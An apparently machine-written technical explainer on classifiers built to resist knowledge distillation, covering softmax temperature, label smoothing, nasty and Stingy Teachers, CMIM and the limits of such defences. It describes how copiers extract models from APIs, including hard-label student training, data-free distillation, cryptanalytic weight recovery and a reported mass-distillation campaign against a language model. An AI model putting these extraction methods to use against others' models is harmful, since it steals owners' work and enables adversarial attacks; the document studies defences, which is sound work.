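# Classifiers built to resist distillation: sparse, reshaped, concentrated and key-locked outputs

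## How a classifier's probabilities teach another model

The owner of a distillation-resistant classifier has trained the machine-learning model, or altered its outputs, so that customers can use its predictions but cannot easily train a copy from them. The copying method is knowledge distillation (KD). Someone sends inputs to an existing model (the teacher), records the probabilities it returns, and trains another model (the student) to produce the same ones. Engineers mostly use KD to compress their own large models into small ones that take less compute to run, but it also works without the consent of the teacher's owner. A company that sells access to a classifier through an API (an interface to which customers' programs send queries) therefore gives every customer the outputs needed to train a copy, which researchers call a knockoff student. Language models can be targeted too. *ADS-C*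 (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure of a campaign against its model Claude that involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Logits, softmax and soft labels

A classifier computes one raw score for each class, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. An API gives out a hard label if it returns only that class, and a soft label if it returns the whole vector of probabilities.

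A model trained to copy a classifier can learn much more from soft labels, the classifier's probabilities for every class, than from the top label alone. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained why with a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times higher than it gives "carrot". These ratios among the wrong classes show which classes resemble each other, information that the label "BMW" doesn't contain.

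Their experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against the missing class, using the test set to tune the correction. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

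### The distillation loss

Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, write the quantity that the student minimizes as

$$L_{KD} = (1-\lambda)\,H(y,q) + \lambda T^2 D(p_T \,\|\, q_T)$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probability vector, $q$ is the student's, and $y$ is the true label. The cross-entropy $H(y,q)$ equals $-\log q_y$ for a single true label, so it is small when the student gives the right class a high probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, is zero when the two vectors agree and grows as they become more different. The weight $\lambda$ balances the true labels against the teacher. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the true labels than on the teacher.

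Teacher and student both divide their logits by the temperature $T$ before the softmax, so $p_T = \text{softmax}(z/T)$. Setting $T=1$ gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ gives a flatter distribution. After training, the student runs at $T=1$. The gradients of the KL term shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ offsets this so that changing the temperature does not change the balance between the KL term and the loss on the true labels.

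Temperature is there because the useful ratios sit among very small numbers. Suppose a classifier with four classes receives a picture of a cat.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 0.9796 | 0.609 |
| Dog | 6 | 0.0179 | 0.224 |
| Fox | 4 | 0.00243 | 0.136 |
| Truck | −2 | 0.0000060 | 0.030 |

Raising the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=4$ increases the combined probability of the three wrong classes from 2% to 39%. The order of the classes stays the same, but the ratio of fox's probability to truck's falls from about 400:1 to about 4.5:1.

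Suppose a student already gives "cat" 0.98 and spreads the remaining 2% evenly over the other three classes. Its prediction is right, but its output doesn't show that a dog is more like a cat than a truck is. With the $T^2$ factor included, the gradient of the KL term on each student logit is $T(q_{T,i}-p_{T,i})$. For "truck", this gradient is 0.007 at $T=1$ and 0.50 at $T=4$, so the higher temperature makes it about seventy times larger and pushes the "truck" logit down harder. Aizawa and Hayashi (2026) describe this effect in *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching*, where they write that smoothing gives meaningful probability and gradient to the classes below the top one. The best temperature depends on the teacher, the student and the data, and practitioners usually find it by trial. Aizawa and Hayashi adjust it for each image during training.

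### Softening without the logits

Many APIs return probabilities but not logits. A buyer can still raise the temperature with a power transform, which raises each probability to the power $\alpha = 1/T$ and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.

$$p_i^{(\alpha)} = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

Zheng and Yang prove that raising the probabilities to the power $\alpha = 1/T$ and renormalizing is the same as temperature scaling. Since $p_i = e^{z_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum in the softmax, $p_i^{\alpha} = e^{\alpha z_i}/Z^{\alpha}$. The factor $1/Z^{\alpha}$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when each power is divided by their sum, leaving the softmax of $\alpha z_i = z_i/T$. For the cat picture, the fourth roots of the $T=1$ column are 0.995, 0.366, 0.222 and 0.0495, and dividing each by their sum gives the $T=4$ column of 0.609, 0.224, 0.136 and 0.030.

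*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the temperature can be changed without loss using only the probabilities, even though many different sets of logits lead to the same probabilities. It also shows that a higher temperature raises the entropy of the output (how evenly the probability is spread) and never changes the top class. An owner who sharpens or flattens the probabilities by changing the temperature therefore hides nothing, because the buyer can change it back. The buyer can't recover a probability that has been rounded to zero, however. If the API rounds to four decimals and returns 0.0000 for "truck", changing the temperature leaves it at zero, because every positive power of zero is zero.

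Softening magnifies the structure in a teacher's small probabilities, so how much a buyer gains from it depends on how much structure is there. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the total probability that three image classifiers gave to all classes except the top one. The median was about 0.006 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), 0.0004 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and less than one in a million on CIFAR-10 (ten classes). They then served the outputs at $T=4$ and trained students on them. The CIFAR-100 student gained 4.7 percentage points of accuracy and the Tiny-ImageNet student 1.6. The CIFAR-10 student, whose teacher had very little structure to magnify, lost one point at $T=4$ and 6.5 at $T=12$.

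### Label smoothing and calibration

Label smoothing (LS) is a training method that needs no teacher. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it as a way to regularize a classifier, that is, to keep it from fitting its training labels too closely. The trainer mixes each true label with a uniform vector $u$ that gives every class the same probability:

$$L_{LS} = (1-\epsilon)\,H(y,q) + \epsilon\,H(u,q)$$

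With four classes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the target for a cat picture becomes 0.925 for "cat" and 0.025 for each of the others. On average, this has the same effect as replacing the true label with a randomly drawn class one time in ten.

Zheng and Yang point out that replacing $u$ in the label smoothing formula with the teacher's output gives the distillation loss at $T=1$. Distillation at that temperature is therefore label smoothing with a separate smoothing vector for each image. Conversely, if a copier flattens only the teacher's vector and leaves the student at $T=1$, then at very high temperatures the teacher's vector becomes uniform and the loss becomes ordinary label smoothing. Anyone with labelled data can train a student on smoothed labels alone, without the teacher, and the strictest definition of "undistillable" uses this LS student as its baseline.

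Paying customers may care about the probabilities too, and for them the question is calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, among 100 predictions that it makes with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins according to the probability of the top class:

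$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. If every prediction has confidence 0.8 and only 70% are correct, the ECE is 0.1. Accuracy doesn't measure this gap because it depends only on which class has the highest probability. A defence can therefore leave accuracy unchanged and still make the confidence useless to a hospital that wants to send doubtful cases to a doctor. ECE uses only the top probability, so a defence can scramble the probabilities of the other classes without changing the ECE.

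### Two attackers

How well a defence works depends on what the copier already has. *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which opened this line of work, considers two cases.

One kind of attacker is a competitor who holds the labelled training data and wants the extra accuracy that a stronger teacher provides. This is plausible. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) note in *Distilling the Undistillable* that a data vendor can sell the same set to several customers, that data leaks, and that many private sets resemble public ones. Such an attacker can use the whole distillation loss, and can lower $\lambda$ to rely more on the true labels whenever the teacher's outputs hurt the student's accuracy. A defence can therefore at most make the teacher useless, because a sensible attacker can still reach the accuracy that the labels give on their own.

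The other attacker is an API customer without the labelled data. Ullah and Khojasteh give this attacker unlabelled inputs of the same kind as the teacher's training data. Without labels, the loss has no cross-entropy term, so the student only minimizes the KL divergence to the API's outputs. As a fallback, the attacker can use the teacher's top class as a hard label. A defence that keeps the teacher's predictions accurate cannot prevent this.

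Ma and colleagues assume the customer has no real inputs and has to synthesize them. They tested two such "data-free" methods. DAFL trains a generator to produce images that draw strong responses from the teacher, and DeepInversion holds the teacher fixed and optimizes random noise into an image. The paper describes data-free distillation as decoding the training data from the teacher's weights, which an API customer does not have. Results against these methods are therefore weaker evidence about a plain API than they appear to be.

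### The nasty teacher and what followed

Ma and colleagues named their defence the nasty teacher. The owner trains a normal classifier and freezes it, then trains a second one of the same design. The second classifier minimizes its cross-entropy with the true labels minus a weighted KL divergence, at a raised temperature, between its outputs and the normal model's. The cross-entropy keeps the top class right, while the subtracted KL term pushes the rest of the output away from the normal model's, so that a student learns false resemblances between classes. On CIFAR-100, a nasty teacher scored 77.42%, against 77.44% for its normal counterpart. MobileNetV2, a small network, reached 69.12% with no teacher and 3.45% when it distilled from the nasty one. Other students lost less accuracy. ShuffleNetV2 fell from 71.17% to 64.49%, and a data-free student ended about 5 points below one that copied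 a normal teacher. Jandial and colleagues later changed only how the student trains, and in their own runs raised MobileNetV2 from about 3% to 71%, above what it reached without a teacher.

The designs that came after the nasty teacher try to repair its weaknesses, and they rest on four ideas:

- **Show only a few classes.** The owner keeps the top few scores and removes the rest, so the student never receives most of the wrong-class ratios. Ma, Huang and colleagues, in *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, take this approach.
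- **Reshape the entropy.** The owner trains the classifier so that its outputs are more peaked or more spread out than a normal model's, in a way that misleads a student.
- **Make all outputs for a class alike.** If every cat picture produces nearly the same vector, the vector adds almost nothing to the label "cat". Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, build their training method on this.
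- **Lock the useful outputs behind a key.** A nasty teacher also spoils distillation for students that the owner would like to help. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Distillation Box*, train a classifier that predicts normally for everyone but teaches well only when the user blends a secret pattern into the inputs.

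## What it means for a classifier to be undistillable

A classifier is undistillable if a student gains nothing from its outputs. Researchers have measured that gain against three baselines. Ma and colleagues reported two of them: the accuracy a student reaches from scratch, on the true labels alone, and the accuracy it reaches with a normal teacher. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student scored 77.44% from scratch, 79.03% with a normal teacher of the same design and 74.81% with a nasty one. The nasty teacher's student fell below both baselines. If it had scored 78%, it would have done worse than the normal teacher's student but still gained about half a point over training from scratch. Falling below the normal teacher's student is therefore the weaker test of a defence, but it is the only one of the two that applies to a copier without labelled data, who can't train a student from scratch.

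Yang and Ye (2024), in *Markov Knowledge Distillation*, proposed the definition that Ye and colleagues later adopted for CMIM, their method of making all outputs for a class alike. Write $A(M,S)$ for the accuracy of student design $S$ after someone distils it from the teacher by method $M$, and $A_{LS}(S)$ for the accuracy of the LS student of the same design. The teacher is distillable with respect to $S$ if

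$$A(M,S) > A_{LS}(S) \quad \text{for at least one method } M.$$

It is undistillable if no method achieves this for any student. The copier sees only the teacher's inputs and outputs.

The phrase "no method" makes this definition strict. The LS baseline by itself can make the test easier for the owner to pass, because label smoothing often raises accuracy. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 from 72.1% to 72.7%. A copy of that network with 72.4% accuracy would beat the network trained without label smoothing but not the LS student. However, an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 reached 86.7% with label smoothing and 86.8% without it.

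Language-model researchers use "undistillable" more loosely. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) adjusts two language models to make them bad teachers, calls the results undistillable, and compares their students with students trained by ordinary fine-tuning and by two standard distillation methods. It tests only against these alternatives and makes no claim about every possible method.

### Why the baseline is label smoothing

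Ye and colleagues give two reasons for using a student trained with label smoothing (LS) as the baseline. First, distillation turns into label smoothing as the temperature goes to infinity, so a student with a distillable teacher should do no worse than the LS student. Second, if the knockoff student can't beat the LS student, the copier may as well train the LS student, which doesn't require the teacher.

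The parallel at high temperatures, which *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) had also drawn, holds only if the copier flattens the teacher's vector and leaves the student at $T=1$. The standard loss flattens both. Suppose there are $K$ classes, and let $v$ be the teacher's logits and $z$ the student's. For large $T$, the teacher's probability for class $i$ is about $\frac{1}{K}\bigl(1+\frac{v_i-\bar v}{T}\bigr)$, where $\bar v$ is the average logit, and the same approximation works for the student. Putting both into the KL divergence gives

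$$T^2 D(p_T\,\|\,q_T) \;\to\; \frac{1}{2K}\sum_i \bigl[(v_i-\bar v)-(z_i-\bar z)\bigr]^2.$$

The teacher is still there. At infinite temperature, the student has to match every difference between the teacher's logits.

Experiments also show that label smoothing and distillation have different effects. When Zheng and Yang trained the same small network on CIFAR-100 with each method, label smoothing made its outputs more spread out than ordinary training did, while standard distillation at $T=4$ made them more peaked. Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, tested both methods on four text classification tasks and found that they push a student's confidence in opposite directions in most settings.

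This doesn't lower the baseline, because a copier with labels can always ignore the teacher and train the LS student. A teacher is undistillable if learning from it can't make a student better than that baseline.

In 2019, before anyone applied the argument about incentives to defences, Müller and colleagues wrote that distillation is only useful if it gives the student more than label smoothing does. They distilled ResNet-56 teachers into AlexNet students on CIFAR-10 and compared them with students trained with label smoothing instead of distillation. The distilled students did better at every temperature tested when their teacher had trained on ordinary labels. Training the teacher with label smoothing made it more accurate, but its students then did no better than the label-smoothed students and sometimes did worse.

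A copier can also beat the LS student for reasons that have little to do with the teacher. Zheng and Yang distilled a ResNet-56 into a ResNet-20, which scored 69.06% on CIFAR-100 when trained without a teacher. Standard distillation raised this to 70.66%, and leaving the student's temperature at $T=1$ raised it to 71.83% with the same teacher. They prove that this change adds a term to the loss that favors more spread-out student probabilities and doesn't contain the teacher's outputs. If a method like this beats the LS student, part of the margin may come from better training, so a fair test would give the LS student the same training improvement.

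### One success against many failures

Failed attempts to distill a teacher, however many, cannot prove that it is undistillable, because a single method that works would prove otherwise. Ma and colleagues wrote that no student could learn from a nasty teacher, and Jandial and colleagues refuted this a year later.

Teachers trained with label smoothing are another example. They appeared useless for distillation in an experiment by Müller and colleagues. Ye and colleagues tried seven methods of distilling such a teacher, a ResNet-50, into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 trained with label smoothing instead of distillation scored 78.76%. Standard distillation reached only 77.72%, and five other methods also fell short of the baseline. Only decoupled knowledge distillation, which separates the loss on the true class from the loss on the other classes, beat it, at 79.37%. The teacher would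 have seemed undistillable if they had tested only the other six methods.

Yang and Ye call a classifier KD-resistant to a specific method if that method fails to produce a student better than the LS student, which is a weaker claim than undistillability. They report that nasty teachers were KD-resistant to the leading earlier methods but could be distilled with their own method, Markov knowledge distillation. Ye and colleagues tested CMIM with seven methods on eight teacher–student pairs, and all 56 knockoff students scored below their LS students. This shows resistance only to those seven methods. The paper calls the models undistillable by all tested methods and says that a formal proof remains an open challenge.

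The definition also sets no minimum difference in accuracy. In the same experiments, the best student of a Stingy Teacher scored 72.67% against 72.65% for the LS student, so the teacher counted as distillable. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so the difference is two images, averaged over three runs. One of the CMIM students fell short by 0.07 points, or seven images. Random choices in training can easily produce differences this small in either direction.

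### A teacher with one fixed vector per class

Suppose an owner replaces a four-class classifier's outputs with a lookup table. For every picture whose top class is "cat", the API returns 0.925 for "cat" and 0.025 for each of the other three classes. It follows the same pattern when another class is on top. These values are the label smoothing targets with $\epsilon=0.1$.

If a copier holds the labelled training images and the classifier gets all of them right, the vector for each image depends only on the label the copier already has. The copier learns nothing new from it, and distillation at $T=1$ without the true labels is exactly label smoothing. No method can use this teacher to beat the LS student, so the teacher is undistillable by the definition. The teacher also predicts as accurately as before.

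A copier with 50,000 unlabelled photographs is in a very different position, because it cannot train the LS student without labels. If the classifier is right on 78% of such photographs, the API supplies about 39,000 correct labels for the copier to train on. This teacher will therefore label all of the copier's data even though it is undistillable.

Even a competitor with the training set could send the classifier extra unlabelled photographs and train on its answers, and might well beat an LS student that never saw those photographs. The lookup table is undistillable only if the competitor uses only images that already have labels. The definition has to include this restriction, or almost any accurate classifier could count as distillable.

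The CMIM results include a real case of this kind. Knockoff Nets, one of the seven methods, trains the student only on inputs and the teacher's predictions for them. With a CMIM teacher that scored 73.84% on CIFAR-100, it produced a student that scored 66.89%. Ye and colleagues count this as a failure because the LS student scored 71.94%. But someone without labels, who would otherwise have to guess and be right 1% of the time, would get most of the teacher's accuracy this way.

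### The limit on defences that keep the top class

The same reasoning gives a limit for every defence that leaves the top class alone. Let $f$ be the original classifier and $g$ the defended one, with the same top class on every input. A copier can discard everything in $g$'s output except the top class. The resulting training set is identical to the one that $f$ would have given, so the student is too. Write $A_{hard}(f)$ for the accuracy of the best student trained on these hard labels, and $A_{best}$ for the best accuracy a copier can get by any use of the outputs. Then $A_{best}(g) \ge A_{hard}(f)$, and therefore

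$$A_{best}(f) - A_{best}(g) \;\le\; A_{best}(f) - A_{hard}(f).$$

The left side is the damage the defence does to the copier. The right side is the advantage of soft labels over hard ones, which is the most the defence can remove. Defences that retrain the classifier change some of its top classes, so the inequality doesn't apply to them exactly. But if the new classifier is as accurate as the old one, its hard labels should be about as useful to a copier. An owner can exceed the limit by returning wrong top classes, but customers would get them too.

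### How much copiers get from hard labels

How much protection this leaves depends on how good a copy an attacker can make from hard labels. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, attacked image classifiers that returned only the top class, as they say many commercial APIs do. They submitted 5,000 unlabelled photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and trained the last layer of a publicly available vision model on the answers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, used generated pictures instead of real photographs. They gave an image generator prompts such as "a photo of a church", trained a student on the resulting pictures with the class names as labels, and then trained it further on the target's hard labels.

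| Experiment | Task | Target's accuracy | Queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and Varma | CIFAR-10 | 97.61% | 5,000 | 94.53% |
| Raj and Varma | Indoor-67 (67 kinds of room) | 87.39% | 5,000 | 59.03% |
| Raj and Varma | Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) | 94.13% | 5,000 | 62.83% |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 5,000 | 81.51% |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 79.89% | 150,000 | 60.51% |

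The copies are good when there are ten classes and much weaker when there are more. One likely reason is that 5,000 queries over 256 classes is about 20 per class.

Not all of this accuracy comes from the target. Shi and colleagues' student already scored 80.6% on CIFAR-10 before sending any queries, so the first 5,000 hard labels added only about one point. With 200,000 queries it reached 87.86%. The target mattered more on CIFAR-100, where the student scored 45.5% without queries and gained 15 points from 150,000 of them. Raj and Varma don't report how accurate their copier would be without the target, but in one experiment the copy scored 82.97% and the target only 80.74%. The copy can't have got all its accuracy from a less accurate model, and the public vision model it started from is the obvious source of the rest.

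Cryptographers have gone further and recovered a network's weights from hard labels. In the networks they attack, each neuron is either off or passes on its input, so the boundary between two classes is made of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches. An attacker who finds these bends can work out the weights layer by layer. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack on networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Their copies matched the original's labels more than 98% of the time.

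Those networks had only 16 neurons in each of four or six hidden layers, and depth is a serious obstacle. A neuron that is almost always on produces hardly any bends, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that finding inputs where it switches becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. *Normal Alignment* (2026) finds a similar problem with determining the signs of the weights in deep layers. For a large commercial classifier, training a student on the labels is the more realistic threat.

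Some copiers don't need an accurate student. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, which compares the copy with the true labels, from fidelity, which compares it with the target's predictions. An attacker can use a copy to find small changes to an image that make the target misclassify it. Shi and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a copy made from hard labels, and their best attack succeeded about 71% of the time. A student can be worse than the LS student and still be useful for this kind of attack, so an undistillable teacher can still be vulnerable to it.

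### What a defence can still achieve

The hard-label limit matters less when attackers already have labels, as many do. For a competitor with the same training set, the teacher's hard labels mostly repeat the ones it has, so only the soft labels are useful. A defence that makes the soft labels useless removes everything this competitor could gain from querying the teacher on that set. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, a normal teacher raised its students' accuracy by between 0.2 and 4.3 points over training from scratch, so the defence would deny the competitor a gain of roughly that size. A few points can matter a great deal between two companies selling the same service.

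Attackers with no labels of their own are also worse off when they can get only hard labels from the classifier. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that each hard label gives a copier less useful information than a soft one, which lowers the risk of theft but doesn't remove it. The attacker may have to pay for more queries.

But an owner can get this protection without training a special classifier, by returning only the top class. An API that does so reaches the limit exactly, because the copier gets only hard labels. A trained defence is worthwhile only if customers need the probabilities and can still rely on them after the defence has changed them.

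## Showing only a few classes

An owner can also return only the top few probabilities, rather than all of them or just the top class. Ma, Huang and colleagues took this approach in the Stingy Teacher, which they presented at a workshop in 2022. Their first author, Haoyu Ma, had led the work on nasty teachers a year earlier.

The owner starts with an ordinary trained classifier and doesn't retrain it. For each input, the owner keeps the $N$ highest logits and sets the others to minus infinity:

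$$z_i^{ST} = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } i \in M \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is the set of the $N$ top classes for that input, so it varies from picture to picture. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, the softmax gives every removed class a probability of zero and divides the total probability among the kept ones. The ratios between the kept classes' probabilities stay the same, and so does the top class, so the defended classifier is exactly as accurate as the original.

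The four-class cat picture with logits 10, 6, 4 and −2 had probabilities of 0.9796 for "cat" and 0.0179 for "dog". With $N=2$ these become 0.982 and 0.018, and "fox" and "truck" both become zero. A customer who wants the classifier's confidence in its top class sees almost the same number, but anyone who needs the smaller probabilities no longer gets them. A copier can no longer see that a fox resembles a cat more than a truck does.

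### The argument from sparsity

Ma, Huang and colleagues wanted to explain why nasty teachers do so much harm even though their top class is still correct. They had noticed that these teachers tend to produce sparse and noisy logits, with high values for only a few classes. In their workshop abstract, they identify sparsity as the key to this harm. On this view, the Stingy Teacher is a less noisy nasty teacher, because its outputs are sparse but keep the true resemblances among the classes it shows.

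With a sparse target, the KL divergence that the student minimizes has terms only for the kept classes:

$$D(p_T\,\|\,q_T) = \sum_{i\in M} p_{T,i}\,\log\frac{p_{T,i}}{q_{T,i}}$$

The student can reduce this by moving its probability into $M$. If the teacher's kept probabilities are all close to $1/N$, the loss is smallest when the student's are too. The student then learns only that the picture shows one of $N$ classes, whereas a hard label would identify the class. This is why Ma, Huang and colleagues expect a student trained on sparse outputs to do worse than one trained on hard labels.

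The argument holds only if the kept probabilities are nearly equal, which results from a high temperature, not from sparsity. Students learn well from hard labels, which are the sparsest possible output ($N=1$).

### How temperature changes the target

Suppose a classifier has 100 classes and the owner keeps 20. The right class has a logit of 12, and the other 19 kept classes each have a logit of 4.

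| Temperature | Right class | Each other kept class | Share of the loss from telling the right class from the other kept ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 0.03% | 65% |
| 4 | 28.0% | 3.8% | 15% |
| 20 | 7.3% | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The last column assumes a student that starts by assigning a probability of 1% to each of the 100 classes. At $T=20$, its KL divergence from the target is 1.614. If the student learns only which 20 classes the owner kept, and assigns 5% to each, the divergence falls to 0.005. This removes 99.7% of the loss, although the student still can't identify the input's class.

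Flat targets aren't harmful in themselves. If the 80 removed logits were all 0 and the owner showed them, the right class would get only 1.7% at $T=20$, but students routinely learn from normal teachers at that temperature. At high temperatures, a student of a normal teacher has to match the differences between the teacher's logits, including the difference of 8 here between the right class and its nearest rivals. But the Stingy Teacher's removed logits are infinitely far below the kept ones, and no student can match an infinite difference.

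The gradient on each student logit is $T(q_{T,i}-p_{T,i})$. For a removed class, $p_{T,i}$ is zero, so the gradient is positive however low the student's probability is, and training keeps pushing the logit down. The logit has to fall further at higher temperatures. Suppose a student has the kept logits exactly right, at 12 and 4. For the 80 removed classes to hold less than 1% of its probability in total, their logits need to be below 3 at $T=1$, below −19 at $T=4$ and below −115 at $T=20$.

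So at $T=20$ the student has to produce a gap of more than 100 between kept and removed classes, with a different set of kept classes for many images. It also has to get a difference of 8 right among the kept classes, and a modest error in the large gap can be bigger than that difference. At $T=1$ the problem disappears because the 80 removed classes would have held only 0.05% of the full teacher's probability, so removing them barely changes the target.

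The copier chooses the temperature, since a power transform can undo any softening by the owner. At $T=1$ the copier loses the benefit of softening, but the truncation introduces little error into the student's training.

### What students lost in experiments

Ma, Huang and colleagues reported that the Stingy Teacher hurt students more than a nasty teacher did, in both standard and data-free distillation. The data-free result is weak evidence of how well the method protects an API, since an attacker who has the weights can skip the truncation and read all the logits.

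In *Adversarial Sparse Teacher*, Yilmaz and Keles (2024) reproduced the standard attack with a ResNet-18 teacher. They used the temperatures from the original work on nasty teachers, 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100. ResNetC-20 and ResNetC-32 are small networks designed for CIFAR-10.

| Data | Student | No teacher | Normal teacher | Stingy Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, T = 4 | Five-layer network | 86.64% | 87.76% | 83.11% |
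| CIFAR-10, T = 4 | ResNetC-20 | 92.37% | 92.27% | 67.98% |
| CIFAR-10, T = 4 | ResNetC-32 | 93.41% | 92.94% | 74.08% |
| CIFAR-10, T = 4 | ResNet-18 | 95.03% | 95.39% | 92.47% |
| CIFAR-100, T = 20 | ShuffleNetV2 | 72.10% | 74.38% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100, T = 20 | ResNet-18 | 78.28% | 79.12% | 55.30% |

Every student did worse than it would have done alone, and four of the six lost about 20 points or more. But these students kept learning from the teacher even though it was harming them. A copier with labels would stop using the teacher and lose only the gain a normal teacher would have given, which was at most 2.3 points. The two ResNetC students had no such gain to lose, because they did slightly worse with a normal teacher than alone.

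The closest to a direct comparison of the damage at different temperatures uses a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100. Yilmaz and Keles' student reached 54.22% with 20 classes kept and $T=20$. Ye and colleagues' student reached 78.96% with 10 classes kept and $T=4$, slightly above their LS student. The two groups used different settings, so temperature may not account for all of the 25-point gap. Keeping fewer classes also helps the student. In the example above, the right class would get 45% with 10 classes kept at $T=4$, against 7% with 20 kept at $T=20$. Still, the damage at $T=20$ is weak evidence of how a copier would fare if free to choose a lower temperature.

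The CIFAR-10 results show that $T=4$ isn't always safe, but they are hard to interpret. ResNetC-20 lost 24 points and ResNet-18 less than 3, which suggests that small students lose more accuracy, but the five-layer network was the least accurate student on its own and lost only 3.5. It was also the only one that Yilmaz and Keles trained with Adam, which rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients. The others used plain gradient descent with momentum and a high initial learning rate, which may have made them more sensitive to the constant push on the removed logits. This is a guess, since nobody has run the comparison that would settle it.

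Yilmaz and Keles's stated settings also have a problem. They say they kept a tenth of the classes on CIFAR-10, which would be one class out of ten. Every output would then be a hard label from a very accurate teacher, which could hardly lower a student's accuracy by 24 points, so they probably kept more than one class.

Yilmaz and Keles also tried training the sparse outputs into the teacher's weights, so that someone with the weights couldn't skip the truncation, but this did far less harm to students.

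### Truncated outputs in cooperative distillation

People who want distillation to work also truncate outputs, to save storage. A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and it often has more than 100,000 of them. Storing a probability for each token at every position in a large training text takes an enormous amount of space, so they store only the $K$ highest probabilities at each position.

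Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that keeping only the top $K$ tokens gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. The student minimizes its loss by giving each kept token $p_i/P$ instead of $p_i$, where $P$ is the total probability of the kept tokens, and giving every other token zero. At $T=4$, the cat picture's probabilities were 0.609, 0.224, 0.136 and 0.030. Keeping two gives $P=0.833$, so "cat" rises to 0.731 and "dog" to 0.269. Even a student that already matches the full teacher exactly is pulled away from it, because the gradients push its kept logits up and its other logits down.

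The students end up less accurate and less well calibrated. Anshumann and colleagues found that with a small enough $K$, distillation was worse than not distilling. They also saw the calibration problem on CIFAR-100, so it isn't limited to language.

This supports one point made by Ma, Huang and colleagues, that truncation alone can do damage. The damage depends on how much probability the truncation removes. A language model often has many plausible next words and spreads a good part of its probability over a long tail, but an image classifier usually doesn't. The CIFAR-100 classifier that Ullah and Khojasteh measured typically left about 0.6% of its probability outside the top class, and keeping the top 10 or 20 classes would preserve most of that. For such a teacher, $P$ is almost 1 until the copier raises the temperature.

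Anshumann and colleagues remove the bias by drawing tokens at random from the teacher's full distribution and storing how often each one comes up. Five draws for the cat picture at $T=4$ might give "cat" three times and "dog" and "fox" once each, so the stored target would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with 0 for "truck". This target is as sparse as a truncated one, and cruder for any single picture, but over many pictures "truck" comes up in 3% of draws, as it should. The expected target equals the teacher's distribution, and because the gradient $q_i-p_i$ is linear in the target, the expected gradient is also correct.

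A copier can't use this method against a Stingy Teacher, because making the draws requires the full distribution, which only the owner has. Sending the same picture again doesn't help, because the teacher returns the same $N$ classes each time.

### What a copier can repair

Anshumann and colleagues also tested three simpler corrections that work from the top $K$ values. How useful these corrections are to a copier depends on whether the probabilities the API returns add up to 1.

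One of the corrections adds a "ghost" token that stands for everything outside the top $K$. The student is trained to match each kept probability and assign the remainder, $1-P$, to the ghost. The kept probabilities are then no longer inflated, and the remainder can be divided among the other tokens in any way. A copier can use this correction if an API deletes the small probabilities and returns the others unchanged, because the returned probabilities add up to $P$. The Stingy Teacher removes logits before the softmax, so its outputs add up to 1 and the copier can't work out the remainder from them.

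The copier can still put an upper limit on the total probability of the removed classes, because no removed logit can be higher than the lowest kept one. In the example with 20 kept classes, the 80 removed classes can hold at most 2.6% of the probability at $T=1$. At $T=20$ the limit is 80%, which is too loose to be very useful.

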